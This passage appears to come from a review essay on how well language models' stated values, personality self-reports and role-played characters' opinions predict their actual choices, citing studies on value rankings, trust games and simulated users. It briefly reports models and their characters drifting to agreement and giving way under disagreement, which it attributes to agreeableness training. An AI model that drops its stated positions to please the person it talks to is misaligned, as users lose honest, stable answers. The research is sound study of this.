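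Personality questionnaires are no better at predicting what models do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and self-control, then gave them tasks from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

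The comparison with people is not quite fair, because research on human personality compares different people, while the analysis of each model compared repeated runs of that model. If a model describes itself almost the same way every time, there is little variation in its self-described traits for its behaviour to match. Larger models also tended to do better, and the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

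### The gap depends on whether a model can abstain

Much of the apparent gap between what a model says and does can come from which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mind the Gap*, using 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ranked the values once by asking each model which of two values mattered more, and once by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

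When the models had to choose every time, the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking of values and its decisions was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons and those answers were left out of the ranking. The forced choices had mixed firm priorities with nearly random picks, which made the ranking a worse match for the model's decisions.

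When neutral answers were also available in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave neutral answers so often that few decisions were left for ranking the values. A researcher could therefore report a wide or narrow gap for the same model, depending on which answers it was allowed to give. Chen and colleagues' results with PRISM participants also depended on measurement, but there the uncertainty was about how to measure an answer's qualities.

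Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs.

### Characters who don't act on their views

The inconsistency persists when models play characters. In the trust game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The money triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a person sends. The models then played the game as 50 characters with different traits.

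When the researchers explained the game to a model and asked which groups would be more trusting, its predictions typically had a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with its characters' behaviour. Some of these correlations are very rough. Citizenship, for example, has only two categories, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

Adding a model's own predictions to the prompt raised the figure from 0.5 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4 to 1.0 for the 8B version, but lowered it from 0.4 to about 0 for Gemma 2 27B. When the prompt contained slightly altered predictions instead, the characters' behaviour matched them poorly in all three models, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30. Researchers who know how strongly people act on their views therefore can't rely on a model to apply that knowledge just because it is in the prompt.

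Models fail in a different way when they talk to each other. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025), Mooney, Woldense and colleagues had models play Americans with different backgrounds, asked each character for its opinion on a subject, and then paired characters to discuss it. The nine subjects ranged from taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. Characters who shared an opinion often agreed strongly, but those with opposite opinions rarely disagreed outright and usually ended up neutral. This happened even when the researchers told a character directly in the prompt which side to take.

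Real people also avoid arguments, and Mooney and colleagues did not compare the characters with pairs of people. But they also found that two characters who both disliked something agreed less than two who both liked it, which is harder to explain as politeness.

Han and colleagues found a similar split when they told models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire answers became much more agreeable, but the models became only slightly more likely, if at all, to give way to a user who disagreed with them.

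### Why one kind of inconsistency doesn't imply the other

A model's own inconsistency is not evidence that it can reproduce a person's. People act differently from what they say because they forget, would lose something by following through, fall back on habits or want to look good. A model that endorses honesty and then chooses a lie in a dilemma may be reacting to the wording. Even if its choices conflicted with its principles as often as people's do, that would not help a developer predict that Dennis asks for short answers and picks long ones.

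A model doesn't need to be inconsistent to simulate someone who is, just as a punctual person can predict that a friend will be late. The model does need to predict which people will act differently from what they say, and when.

Models can therefore make the gap between belief and action too small or too large. Li and Ji's simulated people acted on their beliefs too reliably, while Mooney and colleagues' characters often failed to defend theirs. The settings probably explain much of the difference. In a simulated survey, a model infers both the belief and the action from the same short profile, which leaves out most of what stops people from acting on their beliefs. In a conversation, the model also has to respond to someone else, and its training to be agreeable can outweigh the beliefs of the character it is playing. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* were also too agreeable.

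These errors don't cancel out. A simulated Dennis might say in a questionnaire that he would pick the short reply, because his profile lists a preference for brevity, but then praise replies of any length in a chat. Prompting him to follow his preferences less closely might make his questionnaire answers more realistic and his chat behavior less realistic.

### Training on words and actions together

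A model trained on what people said and what the same people later did could learn how much weight to give a statement. In the invented climate example, it could learn that 42.5% of worried people donate and 30% of the others do. A model couldn't learn this from the six examples in Li and Ji's prompt, because each one showed a similar person's answers on a single outcome, never both that person's belief and action.

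To reproduce the 40 donors, the model would also have to make each simulated person donate with the right probability. Both figures are below 50%, so if the model always chose the most likely outcome, none of them would donate.

There is little direct evidence on whether such training works. Li and Ji used prompts rather than fine-tuning, as did Choi and colleagues. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding models for how they behave in psychological tasks as well as for what they write, but they haven't tested this. They aim to make a model's behaviour more consistent, which would be useful in an assistant but might make the model worse at simulating people who are inconsistent.

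Indirect evidence on whether human data improves predictions of behavior is mixed. In the climate data, linear regressions fitted to people's responses misjudged the interventions' effects on action by about 7 points on average, compared with 8 to 16 for the three language models. The regressions had the advantage of learning from people who had gone through each intervention, but human data can still improve on what a model infers from a description. Training on psychology experiments also helped Centaur predict people's behavior. But the long interviews that improved Park and colleagues' predictions of survey answers didn't improve their predictions of choices in economic games.

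Developers might also use real data to correct simulated behaviour afterwards, as Fan and colleagues did with film ratings. For an assistant, those data could include both a user's settings and the replies they chose. However, Fan and colleagues did not test whether their method preserves a gap between the two.

Pairs from one topic may not help with another, since people's reasons for not planting trees have little to do with their reasons for picking a long answer. A developer would probably need pairs from people's use of assistants. PRISM's written feedback and ratings are a small example. A model could learn from them how people who ask for shorter answers actually rate long ones, and could then give a simulated Dennis a realistic chance of picking the longer reply. The developer would still need many of the real Dennis's choices to find out whether he picks it more often than other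 people who ask for brevity.
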